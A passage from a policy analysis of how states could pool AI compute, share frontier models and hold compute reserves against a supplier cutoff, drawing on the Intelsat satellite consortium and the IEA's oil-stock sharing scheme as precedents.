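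A state's temptation to seize the chips on its territory depends partly on how the members divide the sites. Suppose a state hosts a share *h* of the consortium's chips and owns a share *o*. Before a seizure, it is entitled to use *o*. If it seizes every chip it hosts and its partners shut it out of the other sites, it has *h*, a gain of *h* − *o*. With three equal owners that each host a third of the chips, the gain is zero. A state that owned a third but hosted half would gain a sixth of the total. A non-member host that owned nothing would gain everything it seized, so placing chips in a non-member country for its cheap electricity carries a larger risk.

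Therefore, no member should host a larger share of the chips than it owns. Even then, a government that expects its partners to break the agreement may prefer chips at home to an equal claim on chips abroad, and try to break it first.

Spare capacity limits the damage from losing a site. If *n* equal sites must carry the full load after one is lost, each needs capacity for 1/(*n* − 1) of it. Three sites therefore need 150 per cent of normal capacity between them, and five need 125 per cent. Each site also needs its own copy of the weights and a way to decrypt them without the lost site.

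### Three published plans

Abecassis, Barry and 27 colleagues, many of them at Oxford, propose in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) that mid-sized economies build frontier models together. They estimate that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. They expect the cost of the leading training run to rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading computer cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion.

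They argue that no mid-sized country can afford this alone, but that a group could, because the cost of training a model does not depend on how many people use it. They compare four strategies: importing closed models, adopting open ones, backing national champions and forming a partnership. Only the partnership scores well on competitiveness, sovereignty and cost. It would pool public supercomputers with five planned European "gigafactories" of at least 100,000 AI chips each, and avoid depending on compute that outsiders own or host.

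They report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, and suggest that the partnership could attract many of them home. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes researchers who moved to the United States long ago and may not want to return.

Belfield instead proposes a US-led partnership in which American and allied governments would run frontier training together with companies. They would begin with a pilot project, invest more if it went well, and eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects. Allies would join partly to get advanced chips. Belfield estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could need a 5-gigawatt data centre, after total investments of hundreds of billions of dollars.

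The two plans leave members dependent on Washington in different ways. Belfield's plan would have much less trouble getting chips, but it would be led by the United States, the state most able to cut off supply. The Blueprint keeps the United States off the committee, though Washington would still decide whether to license the chips.

Any such partnership must also choose how members access the finished model. They could use it remotely, or the partnership could transfer the weights to a licensed national body in each member state. Like any copy held at home, transferred weights give members a much stronger guarantee of access but are easier to steal and harder to recall.

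*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), written just after the June order, gives the most detailed budget. It estimates that reaching the frontier would cost roughly $500 billion over four years.

| Item | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips, and data centres to house them | 275–300 |
| Energy rebates, payments to host regions and other ways to keep voters on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Rented compute until the new data centres open | 25 |
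| Buying up existing AI companies | 25 |
| Electricity, power stations and grid improvements | 13 |
| Use of foreign AI agents | 3 |

Leicht presents these figures as order-of-magnitude guesses. The estimate for the chips alone is over 13 times the cost of the leading cluster in the Blueprint's 2028 projection, because it covers everything a developer uses for experiments, training and its own AI agents. The five gigafactories would together have about a sixth of the chips Leicht thinks necessary.

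The EU, Canada and Australia would form the core and invite Britain, Japan and South Korea to join. Members would commit most of their money and infrastructure irrevocably, so that the United States could not easily tempt one of them away. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access without getting a vote. If the United States blocked chip sales, the coalition would withhold the chip-making machines and materials that American industry needs. Leicht calls this threat highly risky because it would use up leverage that the members might need elsewhere.

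### Whether a joint project could catch up

URENCO did catch up with an established supplier. Its share of the world market rose from 7 per cent in 1985 to about 32 per cent in 2020. Bannink attributes this to cheaper technology and American failures. Centrifuges used far less electricity than the ageing American plants, and the laser process that the United States had chosen to replace those plants never worked well enough. The leading AI developers, by contrast, are still advancing. If Leicht's project took two years to produce a frontier model, which is Leicht's optimistic case, METR's measure would have risen about 100-fold by then at its present pace.

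Leicht gives further reasons for doubt. The leading laboratories already use AI agents for much of their work and may refuse to sell the best ones to a rival, so the gap could keep widening. Newcomers have usually gained expertise by hiring researchers away from these laboratories, but the laboratories are now dividing their secrets among smaller groups. Even Meta has struggled, despite having plenty of money and chips. Abecassis and colleagues answer that DeepSeek and Mistral came close to the frontier on much smaller budgets. Leicht replies that the low figures for Chinese models cover only the final training run, not the experiments before it.

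Leicht's argument is stronger, at least for a project that aims to match the best American models. Leicht doesn't expect governments to spend that much, and suggests that sceptical readers take the budget as proof that the idea cannot work.

The case against a cheaper project that stays some months behind is less convincing. Leicht argues that a second-rate model won't help if Washington locks up frontier AI, and that importing is cheaper if it doesn't. But the June cutoff fits neither case, because it lasted only 19 days. A model six months behind would be a perfectly good substitute for that long, though a poor one in a permanent lockout.

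Members could also share machines without trying to train a frontier model. Leicht's figures work out at $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, including its place in a data centre. At that price, the 800 GPUs that one country needed in the escrow example would cost $73 million to $80 million. A dozen countries could jointly own a site of that size in each country for about a billion dollars. They would still need to download a model, license one or obtain one from escrow.

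## Equal access on the Intelsat model

States that owned machines but no frontier model would depend on someone who had one and was willing to share it. The United States was in that position with communications satellites in the early 1960s. It was well ahead of Europe, and the company it set up to build a satellite network easily raised $200 million from investors. Although it could have run the network alone, in 1964 it founded Intelsat with its allies, who got part-ownership of the satellites, votes on how to run them and the right to use them at a common price.

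### Why the leader shared

AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States, forced the decision. In 1960 it asked permission to launch an experimental satellite, hoping to follow it quickly with a commercial system. According to NASA, the request surprised the government, which had no policy on the matter.

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) why US officials disliked AT&T's plan. The company was working on satellites that move across the sky, so its system would have needed many satellites and expensive ground stations. Most calls ran between North America and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to serve anywhere else. The US government wanted to serve developing countries because it was competing with the Soviet Union for influence there, and it also wanted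 a quick success in the space race. Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, would let developing countries connect with simpler ground stations.

The United States also needed foreign consent. Other countries had to build ground stations or let Americans build them, and an international body in which every state had one vote allocated the radio frequencies. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company mandated to set up a global system with other nations.

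European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology, so they bargained as a bloc. They accepted American control in return for a promise to renegotiate later, when they expected to be stronger. COMSAT launched the first satellite in April 1965, and the system reached every continent in 1969.

### How much control it gave away

Under the interim agreement of 1964, each member's votes matched its share of the costs, which the negotiators based on expected telephone traffic. Forethought gives the American share as 60.1 per cent, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5. The treaty's annex gives 61.0 per cent (*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966). Newcomers could take at most 17 per cent between them, and the founders' shares shrank in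 proportion. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 0.83 × 61.0, or 50.6 per cent. Starting from 60.1 per cent, it could have fallen just below half.

A simple majority settled ordinary matters, so nothing could pass against the United States. On 14 listed matters, including the type of satellite, the budget and the price of service, the United States also needed the support of members with another 12.5 points. Australia, Canada and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so the United States needed some European votes. But if the committee had not agreed within 60 days, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points for choosing the satellites of the first global system and for its budgets, contracts and launches. The Europeans could delay the first system but not stop it, at least until new members diluted the votes of Australia, Canada and Japan.

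The permanent agreement, which took effect in February 1973, reduced American control considerably. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations, 1981) barred any member from casting more than 40 per cent of the board's votes, however much it used the system. If the board could not agree unanimously, a decision needed either two-thirds of the weighted votes, from at least four governors, or the consent of all but three governors, regardless of their weight. With 40 per cent, the United States could still block the first kind of majority alone, but it needed three other governors to block the second. COMSAT stayed on as a contractor for six years and then handed management to Intelsat's own staff.

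### What the treaty guaranteed

Any state in the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, could join Intelsat. Under the 1973 treaty, Intelsat's prime objective was to provide international service "on a non-discriminatory basis to all areas of the world". Everyone who used the same type of service paid the same rate. Users in countries outside Intelsat could also apply for capacity. The board set their terms but could not charge them more than it charged members.

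Each country could own and run its own earth station, the ground equipment that exchanges signals with the satellite, but needed Intelsat's approval to connect it. Under the 1964 rules, the committee was supposed to judge stations mainly on technical grounds, but approval required a majority vote, which the United States could always block. This was a weak point, because a new station was not guaranteed service. From 1973, a meeting in which each member had one vote set the general rules on earth stations and charges. An assembly of governments, also with one vote each, reviewed those rules for discrimination.

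The right to technical information was narrower than the right to service. Intelsat's contractors had to disclose inventions and data that came directly from their work for it, and members could use these without paying royalties. But the 1964 text limited this use to Intelsat's own equipment and excluded anything to do with rockets, so a French firm could learn how to make parts for the next Intelsat satellite but could not apply the data to a rival network. Foreign firms also waited years for a significant share of the work. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) reports that non-American suppliers, mostly West European, received none of the spending on the first generation of satellites, 3 per cent on the second, 6 per cent on the third and between 28 and 37 per cent on the fourth.

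On paper, arbitration enforced all this. A member government with a legal claim against Intelsat could take it to a tribunal, while non-member users could only complain. Two-thirds of the governments could expel a member that broke the treaty. Physical control was less reassuring, since the treaty put the headquarters in Washington and an American company ran the satellites until 1979. An order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 could have stopped the service the same evening, long before arbitrators took up the matter.

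The nature of telephone service probably did more to protect Intelsat's users than the tribunal did. A call connects two parties, so disconnecting Nigeria would also have stopped people in Britain from calling Lagos by satellite, and cost the British telephone service the fees from those calls. An AI model serves each customer separately, so a supplier can refuse one country without disrupting service to the others.

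Washington also wanted these countries connected. This made its promise more credible, because breaking it would have lost Washington much of the influence it had made the promise to gain. Some evidence suggests that membership survived open hostility. In May 1978 communist Vietnam, then under an American trade embargo, declared that it would stay in Intelsat. The embargo had evidently not forced it out, though the declaration does not show how good a service Vietnam received.

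### How equal prices lost their sponsors

Intelsat began to compete with domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, with regional ones in the 1980s and with fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Its competitors targeted the busy routes, and under the rule on equal prices Intelsat could not cut its prices there without cutting them everywhere.

Suppose Intelsat sold 80 circuits across the Atlantic and 20 to remote countries, all at $100 each, and a new cable then offered the Atlantic route for $70. If Intelsat could price each route separately, it could match the cable on the Atlantic, keep charging $100 elsewhere, and take in $7,600. If it had to charge everyone the same price, it would take in $7,000 by matching the cable, or $2,000 if it stayed at $100 and lost the Atlantic route. With a single price of $70, the remote countries would save $600 even though nobody was competing for their business,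 and Intelsat's owners would lose the same amount. Because each member's investment followed its use of the system, the heaviest users, mostly rich countries, would bear most of the loss.

Forethought gives this as one reason why developed countries stopped supporting Intelsat as an intergovernmental body. The other was the end of the Cold War, after which Washington had less need to impress developing countries. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001. On this account, equal access ended because the countries that paid for it no longer got enough in return, not because it had failed the countries it was meant for.

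After the sale, the duty to offer equal terms to all narrowed to a duty to continue serving those with the fewest alternatives. A small intergovernmental body, ITSO, remained to oversee the company's public obligations. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* provides for "LCO contracts" (short for lifeline connectivity obligation) with customers who qualify. The obligation is to keep serving places that relied on Intelsat for their links with the outside world.

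An AI consortium that charged every member the same price might come under this pressure much sooner. Free models would compete with it as the cable competed with Intelsat, taking over routine work in countries with plenty of computers and engineers. The consortium would then have to lower its price for everyone or lose its largest customers.

### The rocket outside the guarantee

Intelsat's members had a right to circuits on its satellites, but not to a launch for satellites of their own. In the 1960s the United States was the only Western country able to put a communications satellite into geostationary orbit. France and West Germany faced this problem after they agreed in June 1967 to build two such satellites, called Symphonie.

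Symphonie's sponsors presented it as an experiment. According to the CIA, they soon revealed unofficially that they saw it as the first stage of a working system, and by 1969 France was exploring its use for telephone and television traffic in Africa. American officials feared that such regional systems would draw traffic away from Intelsat. Intelsat had to cover its own costs, whereas governments could subsidise a regional rival.

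In October 1968 NASA agreed to launch Symphonie for a fee if both sides understood that it was experimental. The project's directors took this as a refusal to launch any commercial successor and chose the European rocket Europa II instead. The rocket failed in November 1971, and Europe cancelled it in April 1973. France and West Germany then went back to NASA and reached an agreement in June 1974. Badenoch reports in *The unfinished Symphonie* that the contract limited the satellites to experimental and humanitarian purposes. The satellites went up from Florida in December 1974 and August 1975.

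ArianeGroup, which builds Europe's Ariane rockets, says in *The genesis of Ariane 1* that the impetus for them was an American refusal to launch Symphonie without a "draconian non-compete clause". The final terms of the launch agreement cannot have prompted the decision, because ministers from ten European countries approved Ariane on 31 July 1973, almost a year before the agreement. The 1968 condition and the years of bargaining that followed may have prompted it.

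American launch terms kept changing in those years. Sebesta's *US-European space cooperation in the post-Apollo programme* traces how Washington first tied launches to a European contribution to the space programme that would follow the moon landings, then separated the two questions. In 1971 Washington offered to launch regional satellites if two-thirds of Intelsat's members approved. France had other motives too, including a wider quarrel with Washington over defence and the dollar, while Britain would have preferred to keep buying American launches. The conditions on Symphonie were therefore one of several causes of Ariane. They still hurt the American launch business, because Ariane went on to win most of the commercial market.

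A guarantee of access to a shared AI model could have a similar gap. If it covered the model's answers but not the chips needed to run or train another model, the supplier state would keep its power over chips, and recipients would have a strong reason to develop their own.

### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar suggest Intelsat as a model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), alongside the usual examples of the Manhattan Project and CERN. They expect AGI, like communications satellites, to have mainly commercial uses rather than military or scientific ones, and they draw several lessons from Intelsat's early years. A dominant state can gain from sharing. Weighted votes can leave it in charge while giving its allies real influence. A small group can agree quickly if it signs an interim treaty and postpones the hardest questions, as Intelsat's founders did,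 reaching agreement in two years. Founding a project also lets governments choose which version of a technology the world gets, as the US government did when it preferred geostationary satellites to AT&T's.

MacAskill and Hadshar also point out that the United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. The Netherlands supplies irreplaceable chip-making machines, and Taiwan makes the chips. This strengthens the allies' bargaining position, though it may slow the talks down. The comparison is weakest on the trade of long-term influence for early control. Washington accepted that trade for Intelsat when everyone expected its lead to shrink, and MacAskill and Hadshar concede that it may refuse a similar one if it expects its lead in AI to grow. They consider Intelsat a promising pattern if governments build AGI jointly, but they don't claim that governments should do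 so.

In January 2026 MacAskill published a detailed design, calling it work in progress and almost certainly wrong in its specifics. The nine founding countries are those already named in connection with the split decryption key. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the accompanying votes, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent. Countries that comply with the project's rules would share 10 per cent, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 per cent, though companies would not vote. One or more existing AI companies would develop the models under contract. Half of the computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine would have switches to shut down the data centres.

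Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. Forethought's summary of the design also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the draft treaty attached to it omits this condition. Without the condition, the eight allies would have only their 15 per cent of the votes, whereas America's partners in 1964 started with 39 per cent.

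| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 | Intelsat for AGI, 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61.0%, never below 50.6% | At most 40% | 52% |
| Who may use the service | Approved earth stations | All areas of the world, including non-members | Members, and non-members "in good standing" on restricted terms |
| Price | One rate per unit | Same rate for the same service | "Cheap" for compliant non-members, with no rule on equal prices |
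| Rival systems | One global system as the aim | Allowed after consultation | No frontier training outside the project without its permission |

MacAskill's design copies Intelsat's voting rules much more closely than its terms of access. The draft treaty contains nothing like Intelsat's 1973 duty to serve every area without discrimination. A non-member in good standing could buy remote access to whichever models the project chose to offer, trade in AI products and receive a share of the profits. To qualify, it could not launch cyberattacks on members or, without the project's agreement, train any model with more than 10²⁷ calculations. A country that lost its good standing would lose all AI-related trade with the others.

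### Where the comparison strains

The US armed forces had their own classified satellites, which made the civilian network easier to share. The 1973 treaty barred military use of Intelsat's specialised services and exempted national-security satellites from the duty to consult the other members. Civilian and military AI cannot be separated as cleanly, because a model that writes software for a tax office may also be able to find flaws in an enemy's software. This kind of ability led to the June order. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that AGI will matter far more to armies than satellites did. They suggest limiting membership to the Five Eyes countries, or giving a few founders full access and everyone else less, and they hope that AI might help to detect military use. Limiting membership might well make a treaty possible, but it would exclude many of the states that have most reason to fear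 a cutoff.

Sharing a model's weights could also spread dangerous technology, because a country that receives them can use them for anything and pass them on. Renting a satellite circuit did not teach countries how to build missiles. Restricted remote access is therefore closer to what Intelsat provided. It lets the operator refuse dangerous requests, but it also lets the operator refuse all requests. Intelsat's founders kept rockets, their most sensitive technology, out of the exchange of information. That may have slowed the spread of rocket technology, but Europe still developed its own launcher. Forethought leaves open how a joint AGI project should share useful abilities while holding back a small class of dangerous ones.

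Non-members would receive the service but have no control over the project. If 190 countries shared the reserved equity, half of it equally and half by population, a country of 50 million people would receive about 0.06 per cent, too little for a board seat, which requires more than 1 per cent. Intelsat gave small states more say, since any five from one region could apply jointly for a governor, however little they had invested, and each had a full vote in the assembly. The AGI project's members would also decide whether a non-member was in good standing, and the draft provides no tribunal where a country could appeal against that decision.

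MacAskill concedes that the narrow membership is unjust but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to put AGI under any international control. He may be right about control of the project, but the offer to non-members is a weak guarantee of supply, and accepting it could leave a country worse placed in a cutoff. Only members are promised the right to buy frontier chips, so a non-member would be in the position of France and West Germany, which had a satellite but no rocket to launch it. The non-member would also have agreed not to train a frontier model of its own, so it would have no replacement ready if the project found it in breach.

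## Pooled compute reserves and the oil-stock precedent

Countries with no replacement ready could keep a shared compute reserve, which is computing capacity that any of them could use if it lost its supply. Oil importers made a similar agreement in 1974. The previous October, Arab producers had cut their output and stopped selling to the United States and some other countries. Reuters reports that crude rose from about $2.90 a barrel before the embargo to $11.65 by January. The importers set up the International Energy Agency (IEA) to hold stocks for the next shortage and to share whatever oil was left.

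### Ninety days of oil and a 7 per cent trigger

The agency's founding treaty, the *Agreement On An International Energy Programme*, required each member to hold enough oil to last 60 days without net imports. The agency's Governing Board raised the requirement in steps, reaching 90 days in January 1980. A "day" is the average daily net imports of the previous calendar year, so a country whose net imports averaged a million barrels a day last year must hold 90 million barrels.

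Governments can own the oil themselves, set up an agency to hold it, or require refiners and importers to keep extra. They can also count oil stored in another country if that country has guaranteed them access in a crisis, according to the IEA's *Oil security and emergency response*.

Sharing begins when the members as a group lose, or can expect to lose, oil equal to at least 7 per cent of their normal consumption. Each member must then cut its own consumption by 7 per cent, which the treaty calls demand restraint. It can choose the means, from speed limits to rationing. If the loss reaches 12 per cent, the compulsory cut rises to 10 per cent. A formula then gives each member a supply right, the amount of oil it may have from production and imports:

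*S* = *P* − (*r*/*R*) × *D*

*P* is what the member may still consume after the cut, *r* is the reserve it must hold, and *R* is the total reserve all members must hold. *D* is the gap between what the whole group may still consume and the supply available to it.

Suppose the group has two countries, A and B, which each consume 100 units a day. A imports all its oil, while B produces half and imports half. Exporters then withhold 20 units a day bound for A. The group has lost 10 per cent of its supply, so both countries must cut consumption to 93. Together they may consume 186 units but have only 180, a gap of 6. A must hold twice as large a reserve as B, so the formula assigns A 4 units a day to draw from its stocks and B 2. A has a right to 89 units and receives only 80, while B has a right to 91 and still has 100. B must therefore pass 9 units to A, which pays the market price. Stock draws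 then bring each country's supply to 93.

If only one country loses supply, it absorbs the first 7 per cent itself, and the others make up the rest in proportion to their consumption. A country that lost 20 per cent would get 13 from its partners.

The formula also penalises neglect without a court. It calculates each member's right to oil as if that member had filled its reserves and cut its consumption, so a member that did neither will not have enough oil.

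The agency's staff decide whether the loss has reached 7 per cent, and their finding takes effect unless a large majority of members votes against it. The formal steps can take up to 24 days, according to the IEA's official history, written in the mid-1990s.

### Six stock releases and no compulsory sharing

The sharing scheme seems never to have operated. According to the official history, members had not activated it by the mid-1990s, although individual countries had lost more than 7 per cent of their supply. When Sweden formally asked for help in 1979, the members found another solution. The IEA's six joint actions to date were all agreed case by case and relied mainly on selling oil from stocks.

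| Date | Occasion | Agreed volume |
|---|---|---|
| January 1991 | Gulf War | 2.5 million barrels a day, 2 million of it from stocks |
| September 2005 | Hurricanes Katrina and Rita | 60 million barrels |
| June 2011 | Civil war in Libya | 60 million barrels |
| March 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 62.7 million barrels |
| April 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 120 million barrels |
| March 2026 | Iran war and closure of the Strait of Hormuz | 400 million barrels |

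The amount of oil that IEA members agree to release can differ widely from the amount that reaches buyers. Reuters gives 30 million barrels for 2005, which is probably the American share alone, but the Department of Energy's *History of SPR Releases* shows that the United States sold only 11 million from its reserve that year. In the Libyan release of 2011, the American share was again half the total, and buyers took all of it. That release drew on the stocks of just eight of the 28 members, according to an IEA pamphlet on its emergency system (2012).

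The release of 2026 was by far the largest. The closure of the strait was expected to cut world supply by about 8 million barrels a day in March, or 8 per cent, and 400 million barrels would replace that loss for 50 days. Members announced contributions totalling 426 million barrels, according to the IEA (2026). The United States and Japan together pledged 59 per cent of the total. Canada and Mexico, which as net exporters have no duty to hold stocks, offered to produce more.

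Seven months later members had delivered about 330 million barrels and agreed to speed up delivery of the remaining 100 million, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). They still held about 1.1 billion barrels in public stocks (Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels of oil* (2026)). But Occhino's *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* (2026) reported that a US federal watchdog had found that the US reserve, the largest single one, was ageing and shrinking and had no target size.

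The loss in March may well have been large enough to trigger compulsory sharing. When detailed figures are missing, the procedure in the agency's 1994 manual is to assume that members lose the same proportion of supply as the rest of the world, which in this case would have been 8 per cent. Members understandably preferred to sell from stocks, because that eases the shortage for everybody, while compulsory sharing obliges particular countries to give up oil they already have.

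Doubts about that obligation arose early in the scheme's history. In the early 1980s the GAO, the US Congress's auditor, pointed to errors in the data and the lack of a full procedure for settling price disputes. It also noted that in most shortages the United States would have to divert imports to others, and would gain only if exporters boycotted it, as in 1973. The Oil & Gas Journal editorial *IEA SNUBS BUSH ON STRATEGIC OIL* (October 1990) called the 7 per cent trigger arbitrary and predicted that Japan and Germany would balk if the agency asked them to share.

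The agency had also narrowed the trigger. In 1980 its executive director told members that the scheme covered embargoes, wars and natural disasters, but not strikes or interruptions that would probably end before sharing did much good. Under rules like these, the 19-day AI cutoff of June 2026 would have ended before the formal steps were complete, and a supplier could have argued from the first day that service would soon be back.

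### Barrels and chip-hours

Unlike oil, unused chip time cannot be saved for an emergency, so a compute reserve works differently from an oil reserve. An oil reserve equal to 90 days of imports can replace all of them for 90 days or half of them for 180. A data centre with a fifth of the chips a country needs can replace a fifth of its lost supply, whether the cutoff lasts a day or two years.

A compute reserve is therefore standing capacity, more like a spare power station than a tank of oil, so "90 days" has no direct meaning for it. Its owners would have to specify what share of normal demand it can meet and how quickly it can start. The oil treaty let members count similar capacity towards their reserves, namely stand-by oil production and the ability to switch fuels. But when the official history appeared, the Governing Board had still not decided how much these should count, so members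 had met their reserve obligation with oil alone.

Some AI work can, in a sense, be stored. A ministry can have its archive translated in advance or postpone the job until service returns, but nobody can do either with a question that a doctor will ask next Tuesday.

An oil shortage also develops more slowly than a loss of access to AI. When an exporter stops loading tankers, those already at sea keep arriving and refiners have their own stocks, so governments have some time to confer. A hosted model can become unavailable within hours. If members needed 24 days to decide whether to use a compute pool, it would be of little use, so they would have to agree beforehand that it starts automatically.

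A harder problem is that members cannot transfer most AI supply to one another. In the example above, B could pass oil to A because the oil was already in B's ports, outside the exporter's control. A country that still had access to an American model could try to pass the model's answers to a neighbour that had lost access, but the supplier could notice the extra traffic and cut off both. The allocation formula would therefore work only for chips and models that the members controlled.

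They would also need a way to measure the loss. The IEA collects monthly statistics from governments and data from oil companies, but its staff still have to judge whether supply has fallen by 7 per cent. No comparable statistics exist for inference. Counting chips would treat old and new ones alike, and counting answers would ignore differences in model quality. The best measure might be how many requests a system can handle while running one agreed model.

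### Five states and one pool

Suppose five states each rely on imported inference that runs on 10,000 accelerators (chips built for AI work). That many chips can answer about 125,000 requests at once, under the assumptions of the earlier escrow example. A state insuring itself alone would have to keep 10,000 chips in reserve. If the five states share a pool of 10,000, each pays for only 2,000, and the pool can fully replace any one state's supply.

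| States cut off at once | Chips needed | Covered by the shared pool | Covered if each keeps its 2,000 for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100% | 20% |
| 2 | 20,000 | 50% | 20% |
| 3 | 30,000 | 33% | 20% |
| 5 | 50,000 | 20% | 20% |

Pooling helps a great deal when members lose access one at a time, but it is no better than separate reserves when they all lose access at once. If a single supplier cuts off all five members, the pool covers a fifth of what they need, the same as if each had bought 2,000 chips separately.

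How often the pool would be enough depends on whether the states' risks are linked. Suppose the pool can supply one state at a time, and each of the five states has a 5 per cent chance of being without supply in any given month. If the risks are independent, at least one state is cut off in 22.6 per cent of months, but two or more are cut off in only 2.3 per cent. The pool is then enough in about nine out of ten of the months when it is needed. If all five depend on one supplier that treats them alike, the pool is needed in only 5 per cent of months, but it is never enough because all five states lose supply at once.

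The June order was of the second kind, since it covered all foreign nationals. A pool would work better if some members bought from American suppliers and others from Chinese ones, but Washington has reportedly warned its partners not to join both countries' AI initiatives. States that trust one another enough to share a reserve are therefore likely to buy from the same supplier. The restrictions on Starshield are a better example of what a pool could cover, because they applied to Ukraine alone.

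Covering all five states at once would take 50,000 chips, and pooling would save nothing. Cutting demand would take fewer chips. If only a fifth of each state's AI work is urgent, such as hospital services or the defence of the power grid, the original 10,000 chips are enough even in a general cutoff. Members could also run a smaller model, much as a power company might switch from oil to gas. A model that needed a quarter of the compute for each answer would raise the pool's cover from 20 to 80 per cent, though the answers would be worse. Both measures cut demand by far more than the 7 or 10 per cent that the oil treaty requires, and governments would have to decide in advance whose work to stop.

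The location of the chips also matters. If each state keeps its 2,000 at home, it can count on them in a general cutoff. But a state that is cut off alone needs its four partners to lend it 8,000, and any of them might refuse for fear of being cut off next. Members could borrow the IEA's method for countries that don't meet their obligations, and treat a state that had installed only 1,000 chips as if it had installed 2,000, so that in a cutoff it would receive 1,000 fewer than it needed.

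### The price of standing ready

At Leicht's budgeted price per chip, which includes the data centre, the pool would cost $920 million to $1 billion, or $184 million to $200 million per state. If the chips and data centre lasted five years, each state would pay $37 million to $40 million a year, and each chip would cost $2.10 to $2.28 an hour before electricity, whether or not anyone used it. If the reserve were used for only 19 days a year, each chip-hour of use would cost more than $40.

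Chips also age faster than oil. A barrel of crude bought ten years ago can still replace one lost today, but a ten-year-old chip is close to scrap. Even a new reserve may soon be too small if demand grows quickly. The oil rule bases each year's required stock on the previous year's imports, which works because imports change slowly. If a country's need for inference doubled every year, a reserve set at the previous year's average would cover 72 per cent of it on 1 January and 36 per cent on 31 December. Members would have to base the requirement on a forecast, or buy chips every few months.

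The obvious remedy is to let researchers use the reserve until somebody calls for it. Electricity companies have long sold power more cheaply to factories that agree to be disconnected in a shortage. If interruptible computing time were worth three-quarters of what the chips cost, each state's net expense would fall to $9 million or $10 million a year. Constant use would also reveal broken machines, which might otherwise go unnoticed until they were needed.

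The researchers would have to save their work often and accept that they might lose the machines for weeks. Over time they might start treating the chips as theirs, and a minister might hesitate to stop a large training run to keep a neighbouring country's tax office running. Regular drills would help. The IEA holds emergency exercises every two years, but a compute reserve would probably need to switch to emergency use for a few hours several times a year, so that interruptions became routine and the operators learned how long the switch took.

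### Programmes that already share compute

Europe has the largest public scheme for sharing computers across borders. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which the EU runs with more than 30 countries, buys supercomputers and places them in member states. The EU and the countries that paid for a machine divide its time between them. One of them, LUMI in Finland, has about 12,000 older AMD GPUs, so states have already jointly financed a machine about as large as the pool in the example.

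EuroHPC also comes closest to having an emergency duty. Under its 2021 regulation, the EU can ask for direct access to the machines in a crisis or for its own security, and EuroHPC's director has to grant it. But EuroHPC owes this duty to the EU as a whole, and no member state has a right to a fixed amount of inference if a foreign supplier cuts it off. The usual users are also researchers rather than ministries.

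The five planned AI gigafactories would be much bigger. Setting aside a tenth of their combined capacity would supply 50,000 chips, enough to cover all five states in the example at once. The EU could make this reserve a condition of public funding, and the operators could sell the capacity normally until an emergency. No published plan seems to contain such a condition. The condition would be easier to negotiate before the sites open than after their customers have signed long contracts.

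In the United States, owners of supercomputers formed a consortium in March 2020 that lent machine time to researchers working on COVID-19. The following year, a White House science council published a blueprint for a National Strategic Computing Reserve, which would enlist computer owners before the next emergency. This is the nearest published proposal to a compute reserve, and it usefully relies on machines already in use for other work. But it was meant for emergencies such as epidemics and natural disasters, and it gave foreign governments no claim on American machines.

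Two governments could also arrange a swap, in which each promises to lend capacity if the other is cut off. The IEA's rule on oil stored abroad would be a good model, because a country can count such oil toward its required reserves only if the host government has guaranteed access to it. Britain and Canada agreed in January 2024 to look for ways to give researchers and companies in both countries affordable compute, but they did not agree to a swap. No two governments seem to have promised each other compute in case either loses a foreign AI supplier.

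### Chips need a model, and sometimes a licence

In October 2026 the IEA's members gave priority to releasing diesel, because diesel was in short supply and crude has to be refined before lorries can run on it. Chips are similarly of little use without a model, so a reserve's staff have to obtain and install one before the emergency. Members that use different models should agree on one or two for the reserve and test their own software with them.

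The chips also remain subject to American law. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule would not stop Germany from lending chips to Japan, but a pool that rented out its spare hours would have to identify its customers, and one Chinese company among them might bring the whole site under the licence requirement. A pool that admitted members from both the American and Chinese camps to reduce its risk would face this rule almost immediately.

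The rule also shows that Washington is prepared to regulate what foreign owners do with chips they have already bought, by attaching conditions to the hardware. If it extended the licence requirement to other users, a state's partners could no longer be allowed to lend it 8,000 chips, even if they were willing.

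## Voting rules that stop one state from blocking supply

States that share a reserve, a split key or a model also need a rule for deciding whether supply goes ahead. They have to agree on what happens when a vote falls short of the required majority, as well as how large that majority should be. Requiring a large majority can protect the recipient if supply continues by default, but can ruin it if supply stops by default.

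Suppose ten states have one vote each, and a decision takes seven votes. If supply needs approval, four objectors can end it. Under a default-to-supply rule, supply continues unless members vote to stop it, so the objectors need seven votes and any four supporters can keep supply going.

| Majority required | Objectors needed if supply must win approval | Objectors needed if supply continues by default |
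|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 of 10 | 4 | 7 |
| 9 of 10 | 2 | 9 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 | 10 |

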